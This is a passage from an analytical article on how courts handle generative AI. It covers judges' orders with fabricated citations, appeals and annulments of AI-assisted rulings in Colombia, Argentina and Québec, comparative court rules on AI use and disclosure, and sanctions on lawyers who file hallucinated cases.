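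The judges' public explanations were thin too. Grassley complained that the new CorMedix opinion never mentioned the old one. Neals corrected him by quoting a footnote in it, which says that the court had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion", but the footnote omits that the draft contained false quotations. In August 2025 Wingate described the errors in his order, which had misquoted the law it blocked, as "clerical". Lawyers normally use that word for a slip in recording what the judge decided, such as a wrong date. Wingate later explained that he meant a failure to confirm information, as opposed to an error in the core legal reasoning, which is much broader than the usual meaning.

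Replacing an order also leaves a doubt, because the judge has already committed to an outcome. Neals's first opinion misreported other judges' dismissals as refusals to dismiss. After learning this, he might have reconsidered the result or simply looked for better support for it. The second opinion may well be right, but the defendants cannot know which he did. Asking another judge to rule afresh would remove the doubt, though that judge would have to learn the case.

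A conduct complaint addresses the judge's behavior. A wrong ruling is not in itself misconduct, so a complaint that the judge cited a fake case is weak. A stronger one would allege that the judge let someone else decide the case or repeatedly issued orders without reading them. Even if a complaint succeeds, the ruling stands until someone challenges it in court.

### Why the error may never come up

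All these routes except the judge's own correction depend on somebody complaining, but the person best placed to notice a fake case may be the winner, who risks losing the ruling by reporting it. American ethics rules require lawyers to correct their own false statements to a court and to disclose binding decisions against their client, but they do not clearly require lawyers to correct a mistake the judge introduced. If the fake case came from the winner's own brief, the lawyer does have to correct it, which means admitting the error.

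The plaintiffs in Mississippi cooperated with the state even though Wingate had ruled for them. They had a practical reason to, since an order that names the wrong parties is hard to enforce. A winning party would not have that reason to cooperate if the order cited an invented precedent but was otherwise clear.

People without a lawyer are in a worse position because they may not know that a citation in a signed order can be false, or how to check one. Above the Law, a legal news site, described the Georgia case as bound to happen once a litigant failed to spot a fake and a busy judge signed the other side's order. A litigant who does spot a fake must still raise it properly and in time. In March 2026, Berman reported on one who forfeited the argument that a court had relied on fictional cases. Courts have good reasons to make parties raise objections early, but the rule fits badly here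 because an appeals court can see that a case doesn't exist without a party's help, and the public has an interest in keeping invented law out of rulings.

Many errors also never come to light because the parties settle or the loser cannot afford to appeal. National Magazine notes that Canadian counts of fictitious citations likewise include only those that judges and adjudicators catch and write about. The United States has no official count of the fake citations that lawyers file. In October 2025 the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts told Grassley that it does not systematically track, at the national level, what judges do about suspected AI use in filings.

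### Was the decision the judge's own?

If a party appeals a ruling that relies on a fake case, the higher court can treat the reliance as an ordinary legal error. AI raises harder questions when the ruling cites real law, or when the party argues that the judge did not personally decide the case.

Colombia's Constitutional Court considered a judge's use of ChatGPT in judgment T-323 of 2024. In January 2023 Juan Manuel Padilla, a judge in Cartagena, had ruled that a health insurer must cover an autistic child's treatment without charging fees. He had asked ChatGPT whether such children are exempt from fees and whether courts should grant claims like this one, and he included the answers in his ruling. The Constitutional Court found no breach of the parties' right to due process, because he had reached and justified his decision before he turned to ChatGPT. It insisted that AI must not replace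 a judge's reasoning, and that judges must be open about using it and check what it produces. It also told the body that administers Colombia's courts to write guidelines.

In October 2025, an appeals court in Esquel, in the Argentine province of Chubut, reached the opposite result. It annulled a criminal conviction because the trial judge had left in his ruling a chatbot's message that a rewritten passage was ready to copy and paste. The appeals judges could not tell what he had asked ChatGPT or a similar assistant to do, or how much of the reasoning was his. They ordered a new trial before a different judge and referred his conduct to the province's highest court.

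The two outcomes are consistent, since one judge disclosed his questions to the chatbot and the other concealed them. But the Argentine judge was caught because he edited carelessly. If he had deleted one sentence, the conviction would probably have survived, at least on this point. The Colombian test has a similar weakness because it is rarely clear from a ruling whether the judge decided before or after asking the chatbot. Higher courts can therefore apply either approach only when judges disclose how they used a chatbot or reveal it by mistake.

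Canada's courts already had a test for judges who copy text. In *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Centre*, the trial judge had copied much of the plaintiffs' argument almost word for word. As Lee explains, the Supreme Court of Canada held that copying does not by itself invalidate a judgment. Courts presume that judges did their job unless a reasonable person would conclude that they did not put their mind to the issues and decide them independently. Lee expects that a judgment written with AI would probably fail this test. That seems too broad, because a judge who decides the outcome, gives the AI detailed reasons and rewrites the draft has thought about the case at least as much as one who copies a brief.

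In a dispute with the public health agency Santé Québec, a Montréal care home operator claimed about $1.2 million for places it had kept available. In August 2025 an arbitrator, a private decision-maker chosen by the parties, rejected the claim because the notice of dispute had come too late. A Superior Court judge annulled the arbitrator's decision, called an award, in April 2026. According to *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (Sheehan, 2026), the arbitrator's own analysis relied on an article, three court decisions and an arbitration award that do not exist. The reference numbers of the court decisions led to unrelated cases. Every other case in the arbitrator's award appeared only in summaries of the parties' arguments.

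Santé Québec objected that the court had no expert evidence of AI use. Sheehan answered that a civil court only has to find that something is more likely than not. He concluded that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and abandoned his role of checking the result. The fake sources are stronger evidence of the failure to check than of the delegation, because an arbitrator could have reached his conclusion alone and asked a chatbot only to find support for it.

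Another of Sheehan's arguments holds even then. He cited an observation by Québec's Court of Appeal that people who try to write reasons for a first impression often discover that the impression was wrong. Someone who decides first and lets software write the reasons loses that chance to discover a mistake. This is a serious objection to deciding a case and then having AI draft the opinion, a common practice among early adopters, and it also applies to the Colombian ruling. The objection is weaker when AI corrects or translates reasons a judge has already written.

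### Could the parties answer the material?

*State v. Loomis* (2016) remains the leading American case on machine advice that a party cannot examine. Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing from a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A risk assessment tool called COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its measures, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the accuracy of the information used to sentence him because the company that sold COMPAS kept its formula secret.

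The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected this argument because the scores came from public records and Loomis's own answers, which he could check for mistakes. The court did require every report to carry a written warning that the formula is secret, that the scores describe groups of offenders and not individuals, and that some studies have raised concerns about how such tools classify minority offenders.

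Checking the inputs is a useful but limited protection. If the report had wrongly listed an extra arrest, Loomis could have pointed it out. But neither he nor the judge had seen the formula, so neither could have shown that it gave too much weight to his age. A generative AI memo leaves a party worse off than Loomis was, because the party usually doesn't know the memo exists.

Parties have never had a right to see a law clerk's memo, so a general right to see AI memos would be hard to justify. A rule that treats law and facts differently would be more workable. Judges may research the law on their own, and the losing side can dispute their reading of a real case on appeal. Facts about the people in the case are supposed to come from evidence that both sides have had a chance to contest. If a chatbot adds a fact from the web, or estimates how dangerous a defendant is, the judge should tell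 the parties before relying on it. Under this approach, Loomis was entitled to see his score, as he did, and had a good claim to see how the company calculated it.

### Did it change the result?

Higher courts often leave a ruling in place if the mistake didn't affect the outcome. This helped defeat Loomis's appeal, because the trial judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the risk score. He may well have been right, but anchoring can affect even a judge who distrusts the advice, so judges' own accounts of what influenced them aren't reliable.

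Sheehan asked instead whether the breach was serious, whether it damaged the integrity of the process, and how much it affected the award. He found that it had probably affected the award significantly, since a proper check might have led the arbitrator to change his mind. This is debatable, because an arbitrator who did the research properly could have found a 2012 decision in a building dispute and dismissed the claim again. In that decision, Québec's Court of Appeal held that a contract can require notice of a claim within a fixed time, and Sheehan himself relied on it to reject the operator's other argument, that the deadline was illegal. But another arbitrator had reached a different result on the same question, so the outcome was at least open.

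Sheehan also allowed that an award might survive if the arbitrator used AI only slightly or on a minor point, and that on an ordinary appeal, where a court can examine whether a decision is legally correct, a sound result could stand despite the breach. Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration* also says that using AI will not automatically annul an award. Likewise, the appeals court reviewing the $120 million fraud judgment could uphold it and simply cite the right cases, if real decisions support the principles for which the judge cited fake ones.

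That would be reasonable where the law is settled and the facts are clear. It is less reasonable where the judge had to weigh evidence or exercise discretion, because the appeals court then defers to a trial judge who may not have done either. In those cases a new hearing, like the one Georgia's Court of Appeals ordered for Shahid, is worth the delay.

### What happens to judges and to lawyers

Lawyers who cite fake cases can expect a public sanction. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty and ordered the lawyers to write to the judges whom ChatGPT had falsely named as authors. Browning (2025) describes the case in *The Dawn of the "AI Judge"?*, along with a Missouri appeal by a man representing himself. Only two of the 24 cases in his brief were real, and neither supported his argument. The court dismissed the appeal, which had other serious defects,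 and ordered him to pay $10,000 towards the other side's legal fees. Georgia's highest court went further and suspended a prosecutor who had cited nonexistent cases, according to the ABA Journal's *Prosecutor suspended by state supreme court for artificial intelligence use*.

Neals and Wingate both wrote that they had taken "appropriate action" over the conduct of the intern or clerk, but neither reported any penalty against himself. A lawyer who blamed an assistant would get little sympathy, because lawyers are responsible for the filings they sign. Grassley argued that federal judges should meet a higher standard than lawyers because judges' rulings bind people. In a later speech, published by the Senate Judiciary Committee as *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, he urged the judiciary to adopt formal rules.

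Some of the difference is justified. If judges could be fined for a bad citation, a government or a rich litigant could use that threat to pressure them, which is why federal judges keep their posts unless Congress removes them. A judicial council can reprimand a judge or temporarily stop assigning them new cases, but an isolated mistake that the judge quickly corrects would rarely justify either. The mistake still burdens the parties, though. The CorMedix defendants' lawyers had to find the false quotations and write to the court, and their clients then waited four weeks for a ruling they should have had in June.

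Judicial independence is a much weaker reason for silence. The *Mata* lawyers had to explain themselves to the court and to the judges whose names they had misused. Neals and Wingate gave official explanations because a senator asked, Neals almost four months after his opinion and Wingate three months after his order. A court could require any judge who withdraws an order to state on the docket what was false and how it got there, which would embarrass the judge without interfering with the decision.

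## What court rules allow and what judges must disclose

Almost every rule on judges' own use of AI forbids them to let software decide a case, but the rules differ on how much of the writing it may do. Most leave disclosure up to the judge, and without it higher courts usually can't tell how a chatbot shaped a ruling.

### What the rules permit and require

| Rule | What judges may use AI for | What they must disclose | Binding? |
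|---|---|---|---|
| US federal courts, interim guidance, July 2025 | Most tasks, but not core functions such as deciding cases | Nothing, but they should consider it | No |
| California, standard 10.80, for judges' work on cases | No task excluded by name | Nothing, but they should consider it | No |
| California, rule 10.430, for court staff and judges' other work | Whatever the local court's policy allows | Public material that consists entirely of AI output | Yes |
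| New York, interim policy, October 2025 | Research and drafting help, with approved tools | No general duty | Yes |
| Pennsylvania, interim policy, in force since December 2025 | Preliminary research and drafting help | Nothing yet | Yes |
| England and Wales, guidance as revised in 2025 | Summaries and office work; legal research and analysis not recommended | Nothing, as a rule | No |
| Colombia, judgment T-323 of 2024 | Support that does not replace the judge's reasoning | That they used AI | Yes |
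| Brazil, Resolution 615 of 2025 | Drafting help, but not choosing the outcome | Nothing to the parties, but the court's system logs it | Yes |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules, from December 2027 | No task excluded, but tools that help apply the law must meet strict requirements | To people affected by a decision, that a high-risk tool assisted | Yes |

US federal judges have interim guidance on AI instead of rules. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, it advises them not to delegate core judicial functions to AI, to use "extreme caution" with novel legal questions, and to check all output themselves. They should also consider whether to disclose their use of AI, to whom, and whether disclosure is compatible with their other duties, including confidentiality. The judiciary has not published the guidance, and FedScoop's *Interim AI guidance for US courts aims for experimentation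 with guardrails* reported that a spokesperson declined to share a copy. The public therefore knows the judiciary's advice on transparency only from a letter to senators.

The federal courts do not yet have a permanent AI policy. According to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a Reuters report, Sidney Thomas, the appeals judge who leads the courts' AI task force, said in September 2026 that its 24 members had identified more than 60 issues and prepared 30 recommendations. He expected more within a year, after which the subject should go to the Judicial Conference, the federal courts' policy-making body. In the meantime, practice varies by district. Judge Xavier Rodriguez told MLex that the 94 federal districts have in effect 94 independent IT departments and work "on an ad hoc basis". He and five others, including Allison Goddard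 and Scott Schlegel, have written their own guidelines for chambers. *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (Dixon, Goddard and colleagues, 2025) represents only their views, not those of the American Bar Association, whose AI task force brought them together.

California's binding rule on generative AI does not require courts to regulate judges' work on cases, the work that matters most to litigants. Rule 10.430 gave every state court that does not ban generative AI until December 15, 2025, to adopt a policy, according to the Judicial Council of California's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025). Each policy must require a label that identifies the system and describes how the court used it on any work given to the public that "consists entirely of generative AI outputs". Santa Barbara Superior Court's *Generative AI Policy* (2025) applies the same test, as do the policies in Los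 Angeles and Riverside. For their work on cases, standard 10.80 asks judges only to consider disclosure, so a California judge who signed a ruling written entirely by a chatbot would not break a disclosure rule.

The task force that drafted California's court rule on AI concluded, in a report published with the Judicial Council of California's *Minutes of Open Meeting* (2025), that the state's code of judicial ethics probably already forbids judges to have AI decide issues or write opinions for them, because it requires them to decide cases personally. Six commenters had asked for an explicit ban. The task force preferred to leave the question to the ethics committees of the state's Supreme Court, partly because a broad ban would also have covered legal research products and grammar checkers.

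Pennsylvania and New York are stricter about tools. New York's judges and staff may use only generative AI products the court system has approved, and approval means a product is technically safe but not necessarily suited to every task. The ethical rules in the New York State Unified Court System's *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025) allow approved tools to help draft or edit opinions but forbid judges to use generative AI to investigate facts or add to the evidence. They also forbid judges and staff to rely on an AI tool to confirm that a case exists or that a quotation is accurate. A New York judge could adopt Goddard's practice of using AI to look for invented cases only as an extra check, because somebody would still have to confirm each case in an authoritative source.

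Pennsylvania's Supreme Court ordered its interim policy in September 2025, and the Pennsylvania Judicial Ethics Advisory Board's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) followed two days after the policy took effect. Under the policy, judges and staff may have to disclose their use of AI at work. The board found no such duty yet but advised chambers to keep track of their use so that they could comply later. The board does not require judges to use AI, but it does require them to understand it, because lawyers and litigants will use it. Disciplinary authorities may take into account that a judge followed the board's advice.

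Rules also differ on which part of a judgment must be the judge's own. West Virginia's 2023 ethics opinion, which Gray (2024) describes, tells judges never to use AI to reach an outcome. It calls AI drafting a "gray area" but accepts it if the judge decides first and tells the program which side wins. The guidelines that Québec's courts adopted in September 2026 keep AI out of drafting a judge's reasons. Québec has the better argument for hard cases, because a judge may discover while writing that a first impression was wrong. That argument doesn't apply to a routine order, such as one granting an unopposed extension.

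### The EU's high-risk class

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 mainly regulates AI tools rather than the judges who use them. It classes as high-risk any system intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to specific facts. This class excludes software for purely administrative work, such as removing names from published rulings. It can also exclude systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, which gives companies a reason to understate what their products do.

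Companies that sell high-risk systems must test and document them, make them keep logs, and design them so that a person can oversee them and remain aware of automation bias, which the Act names. Courts that use such systems must assign trained people to oversee them and keep the logs for at least six months. They must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it and register its use in an EU database. These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone them to December 2, 2027.

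The Act is poorly suited to general chatbots because whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose its maker intended, and the makers of ChatGPT and Copilot sell them for general use. A court that officially adopted a general chatbot to help apply the law could become the "provider" and take on the maker's duties, including testing, but a judge's private use of the same chatbot may go unnoticed. National regulators have little power to investigate, since the Act forbids them to interfere with judges acting in their judicial capacity. The EU's rules are therefore likely to work best for products built for courts, whose makers already expect to answer questions about them.

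### One tentative ruling under four rules

Suppose a judge is deciding a motion to dismiss a worker's lawsuit. The judge uploads both sides' briefs to an AI tool and asks for summaries and a proposed tentative ruling. The tool proposes dismissing the case because the worker sued too late. The judge rewrites most of the sentences but keeps the result and sends the ruling to the parties.

In **California**, nobody has to tell the worker about the AI. The judge was working on a case, so only the standard applies, under which the judge should consider disclosure. If one of the court's research attorneys had used the tool instead, the rule would apply, because it covers staff in everything they do. But the attorney would need a label only if the final ruling consisted entirely of AI output, so rewriting a single sentence would remove the requirement. The task force acknowledged that courts would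 struggle to apply the two tests to a document that a judge and a staff attorney had written together. If the judge chose to mention the AI, a tentative ruling would be a good place to do so, because the parties receive it before the hearing and can still respond.

In **England and Wales**, the worker would be unlikely to learn that the judge had used AI either, as would anyone else outside chambers, because the judiciary's guidance does not generally oblige judges to describe the research or preparation behind a judgment. The guidance treats summarising as a suitable task for AI but does not recommend AI for legal analysis, so the judge would have gone against it by asking for a proposed ruling.

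In **Brazil**, the judge would have broken the rules by asking the tool how the case should come out. Resolution 615 also requires the court's internal system to record automatically that generative AI helped write the ruling, so that the court can compile statistics and audit the use of AI. The court's administrators could find out straight away, but the worker might never know because the judge doesn't have to mention it in the ruling.

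From December 2027, the **EU AI Act** would require a court to tell the worker if it used a high-risk tool to help decide the case. Only natural persons have this right, so an employer that is a company would not have to be told. The Act does not set a time for the notice in court proceedings, so a court might give it in the first letter to the parties or in the ruling itself. After the ruling, the worker could also ask for a clear explanation of the part the tool played, provided the decision relied on the tool's output and harmed the worker's rights. If the judge had asked the tool only for summaries, the court might argue that this was purely preparatory work and that it owed the worker neither notice nor an explanation.

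So whether the worker finds out depends almost entirely on where the lawsuit is. Even under the EU's rules, the worker may learn only that AI assisted, not that it proposed dismissal before the judge had formed a view.

### A tax judge who told the parties

In *VP Evans v HMRC* (2025), Judge Christopher McNall of the First-tier Tribunal, which hears tax appeals in the United Kingdom, said in his decision that he had used AI to produce it. He was ruling on an application for documents in a dispute with HM Revenue and Customs, the tax authority. He noted that English judges do not generally have to describe their preparatory work, but he thought it right to do so here.

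McNall had used Copilot Chat, which the judiciary provides to judges on its own secure platform, to summarise the documents. He wrote that he treated the summaries as a first draft and had satisfied himself that they were accurate. He had not used AI for legal research, and he had weighed the arguments and framed the order entirely himself. He said the case was suitable for using AI because it was a case management matter that he could decide on paper, with both sides' positions fully set out in writing and no witness's credibility to assess.

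McNall's account took a few paragraphs and is more useful to the parties than a label saying that AI had assisted, which would leave the losing side wondering whether AI had decided the case. From the account, the parties know to compare the decision with their own submissions. If an important argument is missing, the summary is one possible reason.

However, the parties have to take McNall's word that he checked the summaries, because he did not attach them. They also learned about the AI only from the decision, so they could not object beforehand or ask him to read a particular document in full. His example shows that a judge can describe AI use briefly and usefully, but he had chosen an easy case in which to be open, with little to be embarrassed about. A judge who had asked AI for a proposed outcome and then adopted it would find such a disclosure much harder to write.

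Newsom and Padilla, the Colombian judge, also volunteered details of their chatbot use. All three judges described uses they were prepared to defend, so the public record of judicial AI use is skewed towards such uses.

### Why judges should tell the parties

The main argument for disclosure is that the parties know the case better than anyone else and can catch mistakes the judge missed. This argument is strongest for mistakes that the ruling doesn't reveal. If the AI's proposed ruling wrongly states that the worker sued five days late, the worker's lawyer will see the error and object, whether or not the judge discloses using AI. But if the AI's summary left out the worker's second argument, the ruling may simply not discuss it. Judges often pass over weak arguments, so the lawyer could reasonably assume that the judge had read this one and found it weak. Knowing that the judge worked from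 an AI summary would give the lawyer a reason to raise the omission.

Appeals provide a second reason, because some of the tests that higher courts apply depend on what happened in chambers. Colombia's test, for example, is whether the judge decided before consulting the chatbot. The State Bar of Michigan's *JI-155* (2023), an ethics opinion, distinguishes between using AI to decide and using it to inform a decision, and it urges courts to put on the record how they reached their conclusions. Without that record, litigants must trust each judge to observe the distinction.

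New York's judicial conduct rules let a judge take advice from a disinterested expert on the law, but the judge must tell the parties who the expert is, give them a copy of any written advice and allow them a reasonable opportunity to respond. A judge may also consult court staff whose job is to help with decisions, and need not tell anyone. Much of the disclosure debate is about whether a chatbot is more like the outside expert or the court staff.

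The comparison with a clerk works when the judge uses AI to proofread, find cases or shorten text, but it is less convincing when a judge asks a general chatbot what the law is or who should win. A clerk is a court employee who owes the judge confidentiality and must stay out of cases that pose a conflict of interest. A company built the chatbot, and the judge knows little about what influences its answers. On those questions the chatbot is more like an outside expert, and the parties have a fair claim to see its advice. New York has not taken this step. Its ethics document quotes the rule on experts only to warn that AI output could amount to an improper outside communication.

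Many judges order lawyers to disclose any AI used in their filings, so lawyers have some reason to resent a judge who uses the same tools without saying so. But the comparison is imperfect, because a lawyer argues for one side and can be dishonest in its favour, whereas a judge has no client.

### Why judges might keep it to themselves

Opponents of disclosure argue that judges' use of AI should stay confidential, as clerks' work does. They say judges need to be able to test a bad idea, change their minds and discard drafts without giving the losing side material for an appeal. If judges had to publish every prompt, some would stop asking questions that might change their minds, such as what the best argument is against their provisional view.

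This is a good argument against handing the parties a transcript, but it does not justify complete silence. McNall told the parties what tool he used and for what, without revealing how he had weighed the case. Litigants also know that judges have clerks and can take their influence for granted, but they can't yet assume the same about AI, because some judges forbid it in chambers and others use it daily.

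Opponents also worry about needless appeals. A losing party who reads that AI helped with the ruling may appeal for that reason alone, even though the label doesn't show that anything went wrong. Suppose, as an invented example, that judges use AI to draft 200 rulings, 6 of which have a serious flaw. Without labels, losing parties find 2 of the 6. With labels, they look harder and find 4, but they also bring 10 appeals that fail. That is five failed appeals for each extra flaw found, which may be worthwhile if people's homes or freedom are at stake. If better tools cut the number of flawed rulings to 1 in 200 and litigants stay just as suspicious, the ratio rises to 30 failed appeals for each extra flaw found. Labels that say only that AI was used therefore become less useful as the tools improve. Nobody has measured how many appeals such labels cause, so the real ratio is unknown.

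The task force in California relied mostly on a third objection, that nobody can say what counts as use. Its first draft required disclosure when AI produced a "substantial portion" of a public document. Twelve of the 19 commenters on the proposal wanted changes to the disclosure provisions, according to the Judicial Council of California. Several wanted judges and staff to disclose any use at all, even in drafts they later abandoned. Others wanted disclosure to be optional, and one trial court thought it would sometimes burden staff without adding to public trust. Many asked what "substantial" meant, since it could refer to a percentage of the words or to a short but important passage. The task force decided that it was too early for a definition and switched to "entirely", which anyone can apply. Officials chose that word with public-facing chatbots in mind, so that people would know they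 were not talking to a person. The test is reasonable for chatbots, but it will cover almost no rulings.

It is hard to define what counts as using AI. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, now uses AI to turn handwritten filings into readable text. People without lawyers filed 49 percent of its appeals last year, and many wrote them by hand, InternetUA reported. The Ninth Circuit and two other federal appeals courts also use AI to check whether tens of thousands of filings follow their formatting and procedural rules. If courts had to disclose any use of AI, a large share of these appeals would carry a label, and readers would learn nothing from it about how the judges decided them.

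The rules that judges have written for lawyers suggest that the difficulty of defining AI is manageable. The New York committee's collection of these rules includes an order by a federal judge in northern Illinois, who had required parties to disclose generative AI since 2023 without defining it. By January 2024, the judge wrote, no party had felt obliged to report using a search engine, a spelling checker or Westlaw. Lawyers evidently understood what the judge cared about. Since then, generative AI has become harder to distinguish from ordinary research tools, because Westlaw and Lexis now include it. Disagreement over how to define AI has also slowed federal rule-making on litigation, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. A rule covering every product that contains AI will probably fail for this reason. A rule about particular events, such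 as a tool proposing an outcome, doesn't need to define AI so precisely, because the judge knows whether the event happened.

### What disclosure does to trust

California's task force also feared that labels would cause "unjustified mistrust", since readers might think that a labelled document was unreliable or that no person had worked on it. Experiments outside the courts suggest that this fear is well founded. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on whether people trust someone less after learning that the person used AI. The subjects included professors, managers, analysts and investment funds. In every experiment, those who disclosed AI use were trusted less than those who did not. The effect was the same whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and rewording the disclosure did not remove it. People who liked technology also penalised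 disclosure, but less.

Another finding in favor of disclosure is that people whose AI use was exposed by someone else lost more trust than people who admitted it. But a judge who is unlikely to be exposed still has reason to stay silent. Suppose, purely for illustration, that admitting AI use lowers trust by 10 points and being exposed lowers it by 20. Staying silent then loses less trust on average whenever the chance of exposure is below one half, and a judge who edits carefully runs a far smaller risk than that. Under rules that only ask judges to consider disclosure, a judge who discloses therefore accepts a certain loss of trust to avoid a larger but improbable one. Some will do it on principle, as McNall did, but most probably won't. A compulsory rule would not remove the loss of trust, but candid judges would no longer bear it alone.

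None of these 13 experiments involved reading a court ruling, which, unlike a grade or an investment report, must give reasons that readers can check. Research closer to the courts suggests that the type of use matters. Barysė and Sarel, in *Algorithms in the court* (2024), asked people how fair they found algorithms at four stages of a judge's work: gathering information, analysing it, choosing a decision and carrying it out. Respondents considered algorithms fairer for gathering information than for the other stages. The survey was exploratory and measured opinions about hypothetical cases, not reactions to actually losing in court. Still, it fits Chen and colleagues' finding that human review makes machine decisions seem fairer. A judge who discloses that AI found some of the cases, and that a person read them, would probably lose less trust than one who says only that AI "assisted".

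None of this settles whether courts should disclose their use of AI. If litigants would trust a ruling less after learning that software had proposed the outcome, a court that stays silent keeps trust it has not earned. The task force's concern is legitimate when a label misleads, for example by making a proofread opinion look as if a chatbot wrote it. The better remedy then is to describe the use accurately.

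### Logs, notices and narrower duties

Several courts have tried something between silence and telling the parties everything, such as keeping a private log. Pennsylvania's ethics board advises chambers to track their use of generative AI, and the DC Courts' *AI Internal Use Policy* (2025) lets supervisors require their teams to report it internally. Brazil's courts record it automatically. A log protects the judge's deliberations and creates a record before anyone knows whether it will matter. It also lets a court count how often judges use AI for different tasks, more reliably than a survey of judges would.

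Whether a log would have helped in the known failures depends on who keeps it. The intern in Neals's chambers told nobody about using ChatGPT, so a log that relied on self-reporting would probably have missed it. An automatic log of the court's own tools would have missed it too, unless it also covered outside websites. In Wingate's chambers, the law clerk might well have recorded using Perplexity. The entry would not have corrected the order, but a judge who checked the log before signing would have known to read that draft more carefully. Logs work best when a court supplies a good tool of its own, because staff then have less reason to use others.

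A second weakness of logs is that the parties can't see them. A sensible compromise would let an appeals court read the log privately if a party can point to a concrete sign of trouble, such as an invented case or an argument that the ruling never mentions. American judges may resist this, because courts there have long refused to examine how a decision-maker reached a decision. But a log could record only the time, the tool and the type of task, which would reveal little of the judge's thinking. Comparing the log with the date of the judge's first note of a provisional ruling would show whether the AI's proposal came first, which the Colombian court had to infer from the ruling itself. The log would also have to be kept longer than the EU's minimum of six months, which could expire before an appeals court reads the first brief.

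Courts can also publish a general notice of the tools they use and the tasks they permit. The English judiciary did something like this with its position statement of October 2026, and New York publishes its policy and a list of approved products. A notice costs almost nothing and does not stigmatise any ruling. It also lets researchers and lawyers examine a tool's weaknesses before it affects a case. But a litigant who reads that judges may use AI to summarise briefs still doesn't know whether the judge in their own case did.

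Notices are most valuable where courts are testing a new product. The Los Angeles and Riverside courts, for example, could post notices about their Learned Hand pilots that name the product, list the divisions taking part and state whether the tests involve live cases. The federal judiciary could likewise publish its interim guidance, including its advice on when to be transparent. Neither disclosure would reveal any judge's deliberations.

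A third option is to make the duty to disclose depend on what the AI did. Courts wouldn't have to disclose spelling corrections, searches or reformatting, because a person either checks the result or could not be misled by it. They would have to disclose a summary only if the judge relied on it without reading the briefs, because only the parties are likely to notice what it left out. The parties should also know if the AI proposed an outcome before the judge had reached one, since that is when anchoring is most likely. In the worker's case, it would be enough for the tentative ruling to state in one sentence that the court used an AI tool to summarise the briefs and suggest a ruling, and that the judge then reviewed the briefs and rewrote the ruling.

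The timing of disclosure should also depend on how the judge used AI. For legal research or drafting, disclosure in the ruling is usually early enough, but the judge needs to tell the parties about any facts from a chatbot before ruling. New York avoids this problem by forbidding judges to gather facts from chatbots.

Disclosure by type of use still depends on judges being honest and knowing what their staff did. Judges must admit the uses that reduce trust the most. A judge who would rather not write that an AI tool suggested the outcome can easily avoid this by reading the briefs and deciding first. That may be the rule's most useful effect, because it would make the better way of working more comfortable, even for a judge whom nobody checks.

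## How courts control AI in filings and evidence

American judges can mostly decide for themselves whether to disclose their use of AI. Lawyers have much less freedom because they are responsible for everything they file, and a judge who doubts a filing can make them explain it.

### What a signature promises

In federal civil cases, this duty comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A lawyer, or a party without one, must sign every paper they file. By signing, they certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry, that their legal arguments rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it, and that their factual claims have evidence behind them or probably will. Under this rule, which is decades older than ChatGPT, a lawyer who cites a nonexistent case without looking it up has made a false certification, whether the case came from a chatbot or a junior colleague.

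The other side can ask the judge for a penalty after giving the signer 21 days to withdraw the filing. The judge can also act alone by ordering the signer to explain. Either way, the penalty may be no harsher than needed to deter a repeat. Federal courts in New York generally punish on their own initiative only if the lawyer acted in bad faith, so a lawyer's response once the mistake is caught matters a great deal. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the lawyers kept defending their fake cases after the court asked for copies. The judge wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted what they had done early on.

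How much checking is reasonable depends on the tool and the task, according to the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), which Browning and Brescia reprint in *Use (and Abuse) of Artificial Intelligence in the Practice of Law*. A lawyer who has tested a tool's summaries against a sample of contracts needn't review every contract. But a judge would probably not accept checking only a sample of the citations in a brief, since looking one up takes a few minutes and a single fake can mislead the court.

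### How many cases there are and what they cost

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps the best-known database of court decisions about hallucinated material. It held 2,334 cases on November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). He logged 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth by then, together about three-fifths of the total. At that pace, the fourth quarter would end near 200. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI models and thinks hallucinations are not a major problem for the courts.

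The fall is probably real, though some of it may disappear as he finds more of the recent decisions. The fall is weaker evidence that lawyers have become more careful, because judges notice invented cases far more easily than real ones that a brief misdescribes. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's business court, in which the defendants complained in January 2026 that a brief contained invented quotations. The other side's lawyer admitted revising the brief with AI without checking the citations, then filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases.

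The British figures are smaller. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) counted 100 suspected or confirmed cases by late October. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales this year with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). In one, a barrister in a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies relied on a ruling that AI had made up and attributed to a senior judge.

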